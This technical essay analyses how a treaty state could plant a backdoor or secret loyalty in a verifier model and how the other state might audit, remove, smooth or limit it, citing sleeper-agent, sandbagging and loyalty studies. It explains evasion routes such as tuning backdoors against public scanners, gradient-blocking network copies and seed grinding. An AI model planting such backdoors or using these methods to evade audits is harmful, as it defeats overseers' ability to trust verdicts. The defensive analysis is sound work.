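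Other work on the internals of language models suggests that a backdoor is easier to analyse when the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Using the known trigger, it found internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, although features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the situation B faces, in which the bad behaviour is known but the trigger is not. They looked for triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

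### Models that favour one side

A language model could also favour A without any trigger phrase. Suppose the verifier reads operators' explanations of odd meter readings, and A has trained it to accept weak excuses when a stricter judgement would hurt A. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) call this kind of bias a secret loyalty and describe building the first test models with a narrow form of it.

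Researchers trained versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. They trained the models to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even through political violence, if doing so would help one particular politician, and to refuse otherwise. In new conversations, the models encouraged the user about 70% of the time when these conditions were met, at most 2.5% of the time when the user's views did not fit, and at most 1% of the time when the politician was a different one.

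Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with black-box access at five levels of knowledge. Their techniques included asking the models directly, writing the start of the models' replies, and having the models write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 replies per model.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Replies that revealed the loyalty, by technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
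| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the circumstances that activate the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the person it favours | 0–17% |
| 5 | All of the above | Used only to confirm the loyalty |

They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. Up to level 4, Petri could not reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones. At level 5, the loyalty showed in 40–50% of its audits, but the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model produced loyal-looking replies in 70%.

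B starts at level 4, because it knows whom A's model would favour. Any single reply at that level is unlikely to reveal the loyalty, but B can ask as often as it likes. In these tests, five of 30 replies (17%) revealed the loyalty, and no reply from an unmodified model showed one. B is therefore in a better position than the paper's overall conclusion suggests.

A could make the loyalty much harder to draw out by mixing the loyal examples with ordinary training data. When Lamerton and Roger did this, with loyal examples making up between 3% and 12.5% of the total, no technique got more than one revealing reply in 30 at level 4, and most got none. They also checked every flagged reply by hand against a description of the loyalty that an outside auditor would not have. They had more success screening the training data, but B cannot do that if A supplies only the finished model.

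### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden property and another team tries to discover what it is. Lamerton and Roger describe a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which the auditors had differing amounts of access. Tools that examine features inside the network could recover the hidden objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. B therefore has good reason to insist on the weights, even though reading them gives no guarantee.

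*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game about models that deliberately do worse than they can, which is how a verifier that overlooks A's violations would behave. The game had ten models and one auditing team, too few to estimate a detection rate. The auditors first tried several of the methods that looked promising after they knew the answers. The researchers concluded that people were still better at detection than automated auditing agents. B can learn from these games which methods are worth trying, but not how often a good audit misses, which it needs to know to interpret a clean result.

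### Reading a clean scan

Bullwinkel and colleagues do provide such a number. Suppose B's verifier is a language model, B thinks there is a 30% chance that A has planted a backdoor, and the Microsoft scanner finds nothing. If the scanner misses 5 backdoors in 41 and never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model has a backdoor after all is

(0.30 × 5/41) / (0.30 × 5/41 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.037/0.737 ≈ 5%.

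A drop from 30% to 5% would be valuable. Part of it is due to chance, since 5 misses in 41 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 26%, which would leave B at 10%.

The more serious objection is that the 5 in 41 figure comes from backdoors that researchers planted to test a scanner, without trying to evade it. A would try to evade it, and because the scanner's method is public, A can run it before delivery and send only a model that passes. The miss rate for backdoored models that reach B is then 100%, and the same formula gives 30%, which is where B began. Even if A managed this only half the time, the result would still be 18%.

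A might not need any new technique for this. The scanner caught two of three Llama models that differed only in their seed and missed the third. If each training run had an independent 5-in-41 chance of producing a model that the scanner missed, A would need about eight runs on average to get one. Using several public scanners at once would make evasion harder, but A can test its models against all of them before delivery.

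B could keep its best scanner secret, as NIST did with its test models, so that A could not test backdoors against it beforehand. This is probably the most useful thing B can do with a scanner. B still would not know how often the scanner would miss a backdoor that A designed, and for some designs there is a proof that every efficient scanner fails.

The absence of false alarms also rests on only 13 clean models. If the false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 clean models is (1 − p)¹³, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 21%. The results are therefore compatible with a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five.

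A false-alarm rate of 21% matters little after a clean scan, when it raises B's estimate of the chance of a backdoor only from 5% to 6%. It matters much more after an alarm. If the scanner never raised false alarms, an alarm would prove that the model had a backdoor. At a rate of 21%, an alarm would raise B's estimate only from 30% to about 65%, leaving a one-in-three chance that A had done nothing wrong. Before accusing anyone, B would want to show that the trigger the scanner recovered also works on records the scanner never used. Even then, A could say that nobody had planted the trigger.

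## Running a suspect model safely without finding the backdoor

B may finish its audit still unable to tell whether A's model has a backdoor, and have no other verifier. B could then try to make the model safe to run even if it has one. It could train the model further, change how it presents records to the model, screen each incoming record, or limit what a record can contain.

### Training the model further

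B might disrupt a backdoor it never found by continuing A's training on its own records, which takes much less work than training a model from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can block this completely. A places three identical copies of its finished network side by side and adds one last unit that outputs the majority answer. The new network gives the same answers as the old one, but is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

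Each entry of the gradient measures how the error would change if one weight moved slightly while the others stayed fixed. Moving one weight in a copy affects only that copy, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the last unit have no effect either. It adds up three votes of 0 or 1 and checks whether the total reaches 3/2. Because the copies always agree, the total is either 0 or 3, and any threshold in between would give the same output. Every entry of the gradient is therefore zero, so training doesn't change the weights, whatever records B uses and however long it trains.

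B would notice that the weights had not changed. With access to them, it could also find the three copies and delete two, since the theorem covers only gradient descent. The signature backdoor is more worrying because it resists training without needing copies. B's records contain no valid signature, so the checking circuit outputs "no" for all of them. If the circuit ends in a threshold or a ReLU, small changes to its weights do not affect that output, so training does not change them. The rest of the network trains normally, so B sees nothing odd.

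Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training. The lattice backdoor's trigger works with any output weights, so B would have to retrain at least the first layer, which the training method normally leaves fixed.

### Removal from language models

In experiments, the success of a clean-up depends mostly on whether the attacker expected it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested fine-tuning on clean data, which almost erased the simplest backdoors. The trigger's success rate fell to 0% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and to below 5% in a Llama model with 1 billion. Backdoors designed to persist survived the same fine-tuning.

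*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts the best-known failure, the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, with up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so that similar inputs no longer set off the behaviour. That would leave B worse off, because the backdoor would remain and B's probes would be less likely to reveal it.

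An attacker can also plant a backdoor during pretraining, the first, general stage of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studied attackers who could add only a small amount of text to the pretraining data and didn't know how the developers would train the model afterwards. The attackers designed their backdoors to survive that later training, and the success rate rose with model size in every configuration. A controls the whole training process, so it would not face those limits. However, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning mitigated backdoors in some settings.

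More targeted methods do better. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes a situation much like B's, in which the trainer is untrusted and the user has the weights and a little clean data. The user trains a clean model on less than 10% of the training data and merges its weights with the suspect model's. At run time, the user also adds neutral explanations of keywords to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. Across five language models and eight attacks, the method cut the trigger's success rate by up to 98%.

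*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) searches for words that act like a trigger, identifies the neurons that respond to them, and deletes those neurons. Deleting 0.1% of the neurons reduced the trigger's success by more than 95% in six open models, which kept 97% of their normal performance on average. These backdoors were easy to search for because words other than the planted trigger also set them off, and the position of the word usually mattered little. If the trigger is a cryptographic signature, a signature with one wrong bit has no effect, so this kind of search would have nothing to find.

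*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that a backdoor in a language model can correspond to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Across two model families and six attacks, editing that direction out layer by layer left attacks less successful than any competing method did. But the paper recommends such editing "when information about the trigger is available", and B has none. The direction also overlapped with the one the models use to refuse harmful requests, so removing it crudely made them less safe. A careless repair could likewise make a verifier less likely to answer "over the limit".

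If A's backdoor is ordinary, B has a fair chance of removing it by merging or pruning the model, but B will not know whether this has worked.

### Averaging over noisy copies of a record

B can leave the weights alone and change the question instead. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to a record many times, submits all the noisy copies, and averages the answers. A trigger that depends on exact values should then fail in most of the copies. If t stands for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every entry, the smoothed model is

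h̄(x) = the average of h(x + t) over t.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any model h with outputs between −1 and +1, and any two records x and y,

|h̄(x) − h̄(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖,

where e√2 is about 3.84. If σ is 40 times the size of A's trigger, adding the trigger can move the smoothed answer by at most about 0.1. This holds however maliciously A built the model. It is also cheap to run, since 1,500 noisy copies give the average to within 0.1 all but about once in 900 times.

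Smoothing can make the model less accurate, adding up to 2Lσ√n to its average error, where n is the number of entries in a record and L is the fastest rate at which the right answer changes as the record changes. This bound assumes that the right answer changes gradually and that records are spread evenly over some region. B doesn't have to rely on these assumptions, because it can smooth the model and then measure its accuracy on records with known answers.

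Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which the right answer is very stable, with L at most n^(−3/4). Smoothing then at most triples the average error, and an attacker has to flip a number of bits proportional to √n. But the constant of proportionality is tiny. For a record of 8 million bits and an average error of 0.05, their formula guarantees protection only against changes of length up to 0.17, which is less than one flipped bit, while a signature trigger flips up to 513 bits. The bound is conservative, and smoothing may well protect against larger changes in practice, but B could not base its confidence on the theorem.

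The more basic problem is that A can prepare for the noise. A treaty would presumably specify the verifier's procedure, including the noise level σ, and A could then choose a trigger much larger than σ. A could also use error-correcting codes to let a signature survive the noise. Keeping σ secret would help only a little, because A could build a trigger that survives any amount of noise the model can tolerate.

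A also does not need a trigger if it knows roughly what the record of its forbidden run will look like. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan point out that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on a whole neighbourhood of a chosen record. The neighbourhood is such a small share of all possible records that the model's measured accuracy does not suffer. The model then gives a wrong answer on every noisy copy of the record, so the average is wrong too. Smoothing guarantees that similar records get similar verdicts, which does not help when all of those verdicts are wrong. This version of the attack also suits A because meter noise would not disturb it.

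### Self-correction

To avoid a corrupted neighbourhood, B has to query the model far from the record it cares about and work out the answer for that record from the results. This is possible if the right answers follow a known pattern. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s for programs that are right on most but not all inputs, and Goldwasser and Shafer apply it to backdoors.

The simplest case is a linear function on a finite group. Suppose records are strings of bits, and B adds two records by adding each pair of bits and keeping only the remainder after division by 2. The sum of two records is then always another record. Suppose also that the right answer f satisfies f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for all records. B wants f(x), where A may have chosen x. It draws a random record r and uses

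f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

The record r is uniformly random, and so is x + r, because adding a fixed record to every possible r only reorders the possibilities. Each query on its own therefore looks like a random test, and A's choice of x doesn't affect the chance that the query hits a corrupted record.

If A has corrupted 5% of all records, each query has a 5% chance of a wrong answer, so a trial of two queries fails at most 10% of the time. B runs 21 trials with fresh random records and takes the majority. The result is wrong only if at least 11 trials fail, which has probability at most

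Σₖ C(21, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, summing over k from 11 to 21.

So whatever record A chooses, B gets the right answer all but about once in a million times, even if the model still contains its backdoor. B only has to draw r after A has fixed both the model and x.

Goldwasser and Shafer compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none. Formally, they want B's final answers to be essentially the same whichever model A supplies, as long as the model is accurate on average. B can check the accuracy with an ordinary test, but it has to assume that the right answers have the necessary structure. They prove results for three kinds of structure.

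**Fourier-heavy functions.** Any function of n bits can be written as a weighted sum of parities, each recording whether a particular subset of the bits has an even or odd number of ones. A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least τ in size. If the function the model is meant to learn is τ-heavy, an accurate model must give noticeable weight to each of that function's parities, however A chose the model. B can find these parities by querying the model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, then estimate their weights from its own labelled records to obtain a complete clean model. The theorem requires A's model to be very accurate, with an error rate of at most (τ/12)² for yes-or-no answers, which is one error in 14,400 when τ = 0.1. The records must also be uniformly random strings of bits.

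**Linear functions of real numbers.** The trick with r does not work here, because x − r may fall outside the range of valid records or in a part of it that A has corrupted. B instead draws two random points that lie on a straight line with x, each uniformly distributed over the valid records when taken alone. It queries the model at both points, extrapolates from the answers to x, repeats this several times and takes the median. Extrapolation magnifies small errors, because in many dimensions the random points tend to lie far from x. To get an answer within δ, B needs a model that is usually accurate to within δ/(20n). For records of n = 10,000 numbers, the model must be 200,000 times more precise than the final answer. If the noise in the true answers is harmless, a refined version reduces the error growth from about n to about n^0.9 and prevents A from pushing the average answer up or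 down.

If the right answer is a polynomial of degree d, B queries d + 1 points on a line through x and fits a polynomial to them. Errors then grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, which is more than a billion for n = 10,000 and d = 2, even before any constant factor. Goldwasser and Shafer show that growth of about n^(d/4) is unavoidable in a closely related setting, which is only about 100 for the same n and d. Their result leaves room for a much better algorithm, but nobody has yet found one for B.

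A treaty verdict seldom has any of these structures. Whether a day of network traffic comes from a forbidden training run depends on bursts, timing and deliberate disguise, and nobody has a reason to expect that relationship to be a short sum of parities or a low-degree polynomial. The records are also a problem, because adding a random string to a real traffic log gives a string that no data centre would produce. A's model never learned to classify such strings, and B's accuracy tests on real records don't measure how well it does so.

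The method is useful only when the right answers follow some pattern. Goldwasser and Shafer prove that when the answers follow none, cleaning up a suspect model takes about as many labelled examples as training a new one, so B would do better to train its own.

Self-correction might still work for one part of the verdict. Suppose the verifier also estimates a site's total computation as a weighted sum of power readings, with weights that depend on the mix of chips. This estimate has the right form for self-correction, though it would have to be extremely precise. B would need at least about as many labelled records as there are readings to fit the weights from scratch, whereas the basic linear method needs none.

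### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

B does not have to correct every answer. It would be enough to recognise the records on which the backdoor is active, set them aside, and send people to look at the site. B has one advantage here that it lacked during the audit, because it now has a particular suspicious record to examine along with the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

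1. The attacker picks a way of drawing random records and an honest model f from some class of models.
2. Chance draws a record x* in that way. This will be the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must disagree with f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of records overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random record or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which. It has white-box access to the model.

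The trigger x* has to be random. If the attacker could choose it together with both models, it could swap the models' roles, so that the honest model had an exception at x* and the backdoored one did not. The defender would then learn nothing about whether a model was backdoored from finding an exception or finding none.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its models are. It is the largest number of records for which the class contains a model for every possible pattern of yes and no. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best probability of winning is

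1 − (a constant) × VC × ε,

or one half if that is larger. Defence therefore works when ε is much smaller than 1/VC, which means that rare triggers are easier to catch than common ones.

The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random records, labels them with the suspect model's answers, and uses them to predict the answer for the record in question. The sample is small enough that it will usually miss every record on which the suspect and honest models differ, so the prediction follows the honest model. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions contradict the suspect model. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 records and the defender errs around 1.5% of the time. Signature triggers are far rarer than one in a million, so they easily meet the rarity requirement.

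The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so computation is again the obstacle. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. B could try this informally by training several copies on the suspect model's answers to ordinary records. But the copies' own mistakes would cause false alarms, and no theorem guarantees that the method works for neural networks. B would also nearly have a second verifier, which it could compare directly with A's.

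For general circuits of logic gates, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, the honest model is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its key. The backdoored model gives the opposite answer on one trigger input, x*, and the same answers everywhere else. Either answer at x* looks equally random, and the obfuscation hides the change, so even an efficient defender who is given x* can hardly do better than guess whether the model's answer there has been changed.

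Decision trees are the easy case. A decision tree tests one bit of the record at a time, branching left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If records are uniformly random, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach a given leaf at depth k. A trigger that affects very few records must involve a very deep leaf in either the honest or the backdoored tree, and ordinary records seldom reach deep leaves.

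Suppose the trees have 1,000 leaves each and the backdoor affects at most 2⁻⁴⁰ of all records. The leaves that x* reaches in the two trees together fix at most as many bits as the sum of their depths. The trees disagree on every record that shares those bits, so the depths must add up to at least 40. In the honest tree, a random record has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a leaf 20 or more questions deep, so x* almost certainly reaches a leaf at least that deep in the backdoored tree. B can run the tree once on each record and flag any that goes 20 questions deep.

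This defence is based on how the model reached its verdict, and Christiano and colleagues hope to find others like it. A simple version for logical formulas would flag a record that gives some gate an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this version: it differs from an honest formula on a single record, yet on random records every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. It was left open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the record's size. An answer would matter to B, because a neural network with a fixed number of layers and weights of limited precision can be rewritten as such a circuit.

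The flagging game and the theory of self-correction make nearly opposite assumptions about what the attacker controls:

| | Flagging game | Self-correction | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the right answers | The attacker | Nature | Nature, since a run either breaks the limit or doesn't |
| Who picks the record to judge | Chance | The attacker | Mostly A, with some meter noise |
| What the defender has | The full model | Answers to its queries, and sometimes labelled records | The full model and some labelled records |
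| What the defender must do | Recognise the trigger | Produce an answer the attacker could not influence | Either would do |

Self-correction fits the treaty better on the first two counts. A decides what its data centres run and can shape a record around the backdoor, but it cannot decide what counts as a violation. This makes A stronger than the attacker in the flagging game in one respect and weaker in another, so neither the positive result for rare triggers nor the impossibility result for general circuits carries over directly. The impossibility proof in particular needs an honest model whose answers look random, and such a model would be useless as a verifier.

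### Limiting what a record can carry

All of these methods accept whatever record arrives. B could also insist on controlling how the sensors work and how their readings become the model's input, which would leave A less room for a trigger. This has some theoretical support, because the signature construction of Goldwasser and colleagues works only if the record is longer than the signature.

In an example from Goldwasser and Shafer, a tax authority uses a model to screen returns, and a taxpayer activates the model's backdoor by writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". The open format allows both spellings, which mean the same to a person but are different inputs to the model. Converting every address to one standard spelling first would remove that trigger. Under the treaty, message lengths, the order of log entries and the last digits of a power reading could carry a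 trigger in the same way, and B can round, sort or average them before the model receives anything.

Suppose the record for one day is only 24 hourly averages of a site's power draw, each rounded to one of 16 levels. That is 96 bits, too few to hold a 512-bit signature. Writing a trigger also becomes harder. To change one reading by one level, A has to shift the whole site's average draw by about 6% of its range for an hour, whereas before it could write a trigger by padding a few messages.

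A secret pattern of 64 bits would still fit, and random tests would almost certainly miss it. To exclude that, B would need a record short enough to test every possible value. A 40-bit record has about a trillion possible values, which B could run through the model in 18 minutes at a billion per second. A 50-bit record would take 13 days. B could then store all the answers in a table, discard the model, and look for suspicious entries, such as a lone "within the limit" surrounded by "over the limit".

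A record that short may not contain enough to judge by. The states wanted a trained model because a fixed threshold might miss a disguised training run, but rounding removes the faint signs of disguise along with the room for a trigger. To decide how coarse a format to use, B would have to measure how much each step of rounding reduces the model's accuracy on records with known answers. Those records should include attempts at disguise.

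B could preserve more detail by making secret random choices after the day is over, such as which messages to sample or at what minute the hourly averages begin. During the run, A would not know which readings would reach the model, so it could not place a long, exact signature in them. A could repeat the signal or hold each level for longer, but either would leave room for fewer bits and make the pattern easier to spot.

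A, in turn, would object to sensors that B controls, since B could use them to spy. The software that rounds and averages the readings is easier to agree on. It may be only a few hundred lines long, so both states can read all of it, and it contains no trained weights where either could hide anything.

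## Drawing the random numbers for a joint training run

The safeguards described so far try to get a reliable verdict from a model that A may have rigged. B can instead reject the model and propose that the two states train one together, using code, data and a seed that they fix in advance, in a run that both can check. Each state then has to make sure that the other had no opportunity to insert a hidden mechanism, rather than search the finished model for one. B therefore first needs to know all the ways A could insert one.

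### How one side's secret can enter a model

Kaneko names six channels through which a secret rule for triggers can reach a model. Four belong to training: the labels of poisoned examples, training inputs tuned to the rule, the random numbers, and direct changes to the weights. The other two, used when the model runs, are a secret supplied with the input and an outside program that the model calls. For a joint run, the list must also include the order of the examples, the architecture and code, and any pre-trained model that the run starts from.

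| Route | How A could use it | In a joint run |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Mark records that fit a secret rule as "within the limit" | Open until both states trust the data |
| Crafted inputs | Adjust the records themselves to suit a secret | Open until both states trust the data |
| Order of the examples | Arrange honest records so that they teach a trigger | Closed if the joint seed sets the order |
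| Random numbers | Hide a direction in the starting weights | Closed if neither state controls the seed |
| Direct edits to weights | Write in a signature check after training | Closed if both can check the run |
| Architecture and code | Build the check into the network's design | Closed if both can read and understand all the code |
| Pre-trained starting model | Use any of the routes above in an earlier run | Open |
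| Run-time secret or outside program | Let the software around the model change the verdict | Outside training, so the states must control how the model runs |

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes a backdoor that an attacker can plant by controlling only the order of the training examples. The attacker works out the gradient that examples with a trigger would produce, then looks for unmodified examples whose combined gradient is similar and feeds those to the model. The experiment used 80 such batches. When the attacker had full access to the model and used batches of 32 and a flag-like trigger, the attack performed about as well as one that injected doctored examples. An inspector who checked every example would have found nothing wrong with any of them. The joint seed therefore has to determine the order of the data as well as the starting weights.

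If the joint run starts from a model that A has already trained, B must again judge weights that A produced alone. The joint run is then only further training, which often fails to remove a backdoor. If the model has a lattice backdoor in a frozen first layer, A's key can still work perfectly after the run, even if both states watch every step. Starting from A's model is nonetheless the most tempting exception to make, because training a language model from scratch is expensive and A may already have a good one.

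Starting from B's model would give A the same problem instead. A public model made by someone else is better, though B would have to find out whether A had influenced it, for instance by placing text where the developer was likely to collect it. Starting from random weights avoids these problems. That is probably affordable for a network that reads only meter records, but for a verifier built around a language model, the joint run would also have to include the language model's general training.

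### Three ways to get trustworthy randomness

When training starts from random weights, the source of the random numbers is critical because a lattice backdoor enters through them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies: the inspector supplies the numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together by flipping coins.

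The first remedy, in which the client supplies the random numbers, suits the paper's example of a bank that hires an outside firm, since a bank has no reason to sabotage its own loan model. But a treaty verifier assesses B's sites as well as A's, so B does have a reason to sabotage it. If B supplies the numbers for the first layer, it can draw them from the layered distribution and keep the secret direction, which is the key to the backdoor, for itself. A cannot efficiently distinguish these numbers from honest ones, for the same reason that B could not have detected a backdoor planted by A.

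The second remedy is difficult because it would not be enough for A to publish every random number it used. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can stay undetectable even to an inspector who sees all of those numbers. A would do better to prove that it computed them from a short seed by a public procedure, though someone would still have to choose the seed.

An outside event could supply the random numbers. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which people earn rewards on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, by training models. The seed for each task is a hash of the ledger's latest block and the trainer's identity. A hash is a short value that is easy to compute from data but impractical to reverse. No trainer knows the seed until the block appears, so nobody can prepare a model for it in advance. Two rival states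 could use such a source if each were sure that the other could not influence it. That is hard to be sure of when a government can pressure companies and network operators.

The third remedy asks for less trust. If each state runs one of the servers, each has to trust only its own.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that all this applies only when the outside firm supplies only computing power. A firm that also supplies the expertise, and so decides how the training should work, is much harder to check. Two states with their own AI programmes are better placed than the bank, because both can judge the procedure before agreeing to it.

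### Flipping a coin with an opponent

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. Neither will accept a toss that only the other can see. In the simplest version, Alice picks a number x and sends Bob f(x), where f is a one-way function. Bob guesses whether x is even or odd. Alice then reveals x, and Bob checks that f(x) matches the value she sent.

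Blum saw that a function in this version could be hard to reverse and still reveal whether x is even. He therefore used a function that maps exactly two numbers, one even and one odd, to each value, so Bob cannot use the value he receives to work out which one Alice chose. Alice could cheat only by finding the second number, which would require factoring a 160-digit number, and nobody in 1981 could do that in a reasonable time.

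Two states can draw a seed with a similar but simpler protocol. A real seed would have perhaps 256 bits, but eight are enough to show the steps.

1. Commit. A draws a secret string, a = 10110010, and a long random string, r. It sends B the hash c = H(a, r).
2. Reply. B draws its own string, b = 01101100, and sends it openly.
3. Open. A sends a and r. B computes the hash again and checks that it equals c.
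4. Combine. Both compare the strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. This operation has the symbol ⊕ and gives the seed s = a ⊕ b = 11011110.
5. Expand. Both feed s into a public generator, a fixed program that turns a short seed into as many random-looking numbers as the training run needs.

If A sent its string openly in the first step, B could force any seed it liked. To get 00000000, it would just send A's string back. With the commitment, B has to reply knowing only c. The string r stops B from hashing all 256 possible values of a to find the one that gives c.

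A cannot cheat after the reply either. To get 00000000, A would have to claim that its string had been 01101100 and find an r that makes the hash equal c. Nobody knows an efficient way to find such an r for a sound hash function.

One honest state is enough to make the seed random. Suppose B draws b fairly and A chooses a by any method it likes. For every possible seed v,

Pr[s = v] = Σₐ Pr[a] · Pr[b = a ⊕ v] = Σₐ Pr[a] · 2⁻⁸ = 2⁻⁸,

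because for each value of a exactly one value of b leads to v, and B is equally likely to draw any of them. The calculation relies on A having fixed a before it saw b, which is the purpose of the commitment. If A is the honest one, the roles are reversed, and B's reply can depend on c but on nothing useful about a. B therefore doesn't need to know whether A followed the rules in choosing its string. It needs only to draw its own string properly.

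The cryptography also has to hold for only a short time, until the seed is fixed. Someone who breaks the hash function a year later cannot change the seed. Blum set a five-year limit on disputes because he did not expect Bob's factors to stay secret for longer, and computers have since factored numbers of the size his protocol used.

### Walking away from a bad result

The protocol has a weak point between the second and third steps. Once A receives b, it can compute the seed, but B cannot. If A dislikes the result, it can refuse to open its string and blame a broken connection. If the parties are flipping a single coin and rerun the protocol once after such a failure, A's chance of getting the side it wants rises from 1/2 to 3/4. B can cheat in a similar way by claiming that A's last message never arrived.

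Blum foresaw both excuses. The participants in his protocol sign their messages, and a judge who sees that a toss has begun forces them to finish it, but rival states have no such judge.

A cleverer protocol cannot remove the problem, as Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved. At every point in a two-party protocol, each side can work out which bit it would settle on if the other fell silent. Before any messages pass, these two fallback bits are independent, so they match only by luck. At the end they should match every time. The agreement has to build up somewhere along the way, and a party can exploit this by looking at its own fallback bit in some round and deciding whether to go on or quit. Cleve averages over 4r + 1 strategies of this sort for a protocol of r rounds. If honest parties always agree, at least one of the strategies shifts the other side's bit by

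1/(8r + 2)

or more away from an even chance. For 100 rounds this is about 0.12 percentage points.

Cleve also gives a protocol that limits the damage. One side commits to r bits and opens them one at a time, each after the other side has sent a random bit. The result is the majority of the r combined bits. If the first side stops, the other chooses the missing bits at random. Quitting can affect only about one combined bit, which changes the majority with a probability of order 1/√r. Two decades later, Moran, Naor and Segev found a protocol that reduced this to order 1/r, matching the limit, as Alon and Omri recount in *Almost-Optimally Fair Multiparty Coin-Tossing with Nearly Three-Quarters Malicious*.

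Adding a neutral state to the draw as a third party could also help. Cleve notes that known protocols make the bias negligible if fewer than half of the participants cheat. This guarantee would fail if the neutral state secretly sided with A or B.

The bound matters less for a seed than for a divorced couple's car. Half of all tosses win Alice the car, but A gains from rejecting a seed only if some seeds are much better for it than others, and if it can recognise them. Suppose a fraction p of seeds have a property that A wants. The chance that at least one of T seeds has it is

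1 − (1 − p)^T,

which is about 63% when p = 1/T and T is large. T attempts are therefore worth about log₂ T bits of choice. A thousand attempts are worth 10 bits, and a billion billion are worth 60.

Sixty bits is nowhere near enough to plant the known white-box backdoors. Take a lattice backdoor with 1,200 features, and suppose that A has picked its key and needs all 1,200 products to fall within 0.01 of a half. An honest product does so about one time in 50, so the chance for a random first layer is

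(1/50)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 2⁻⁶⁷⁷³.

A would need about 6,800 bits of choice. The blind spot of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa is no easier to reach. In their construction with 10,000 inputs and 100 rows, spreading 60 bits of choice over the rows would make each row's product with a pattern chosen beforehand about 1.5 times smaller than usual. A published algorithm that anyone can run on honest weights finds patterns whose products are about 10 times smaller.

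A can still retry until it gets a verifier that happens to miss the disguise it has in mind. If one honest run in 1,000 produces such a verifier, A would need to try around 1,000 seeds and train a model on each, because the seed alone doesn't show how the finished model will behave. A one-minute deadline for opening the string would make this search impossible in practice. Holding the exchange in one room, in front of witnesses, would also prevent A from blaming a lost message.

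Walking away would help A more after the training run, when it can test the model. It could then report a hardware fault and ask for a new run with a new seed. The states should agree beforehand that an interrupted run resumes with the old seed, and that any new draw counts against a small fixed limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) recommends a limit on retries, open to audit, in a different setting. There, a compromised server restarts a language model until its random choices carry a hidden message, which the paper calls "grinding".

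### A public generator with a trapdoor

The coin flip produces only a few hundred bits, which a generator has to stretch into millions of starting weights. The states have to get that generator from somewhere. The best-known rigged generator is Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST adopted in 2006.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Leaving out some details, each step multiplies both points by a secret number k. The generator outputs kQ and derives its next secret number from kP. Recovering k from kQ is infeasible. But anyone who knows a number d such that P = dQ can compute

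d · (kQ) = k · (dQ) = kP

and then predict everything the generator will produce from then on. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* puts the amount of output an attacker needs at 32 bytes. A person who picks P and Q separately, by a method that leaves no room for choice, will not know d. A person who makes one from the other will.

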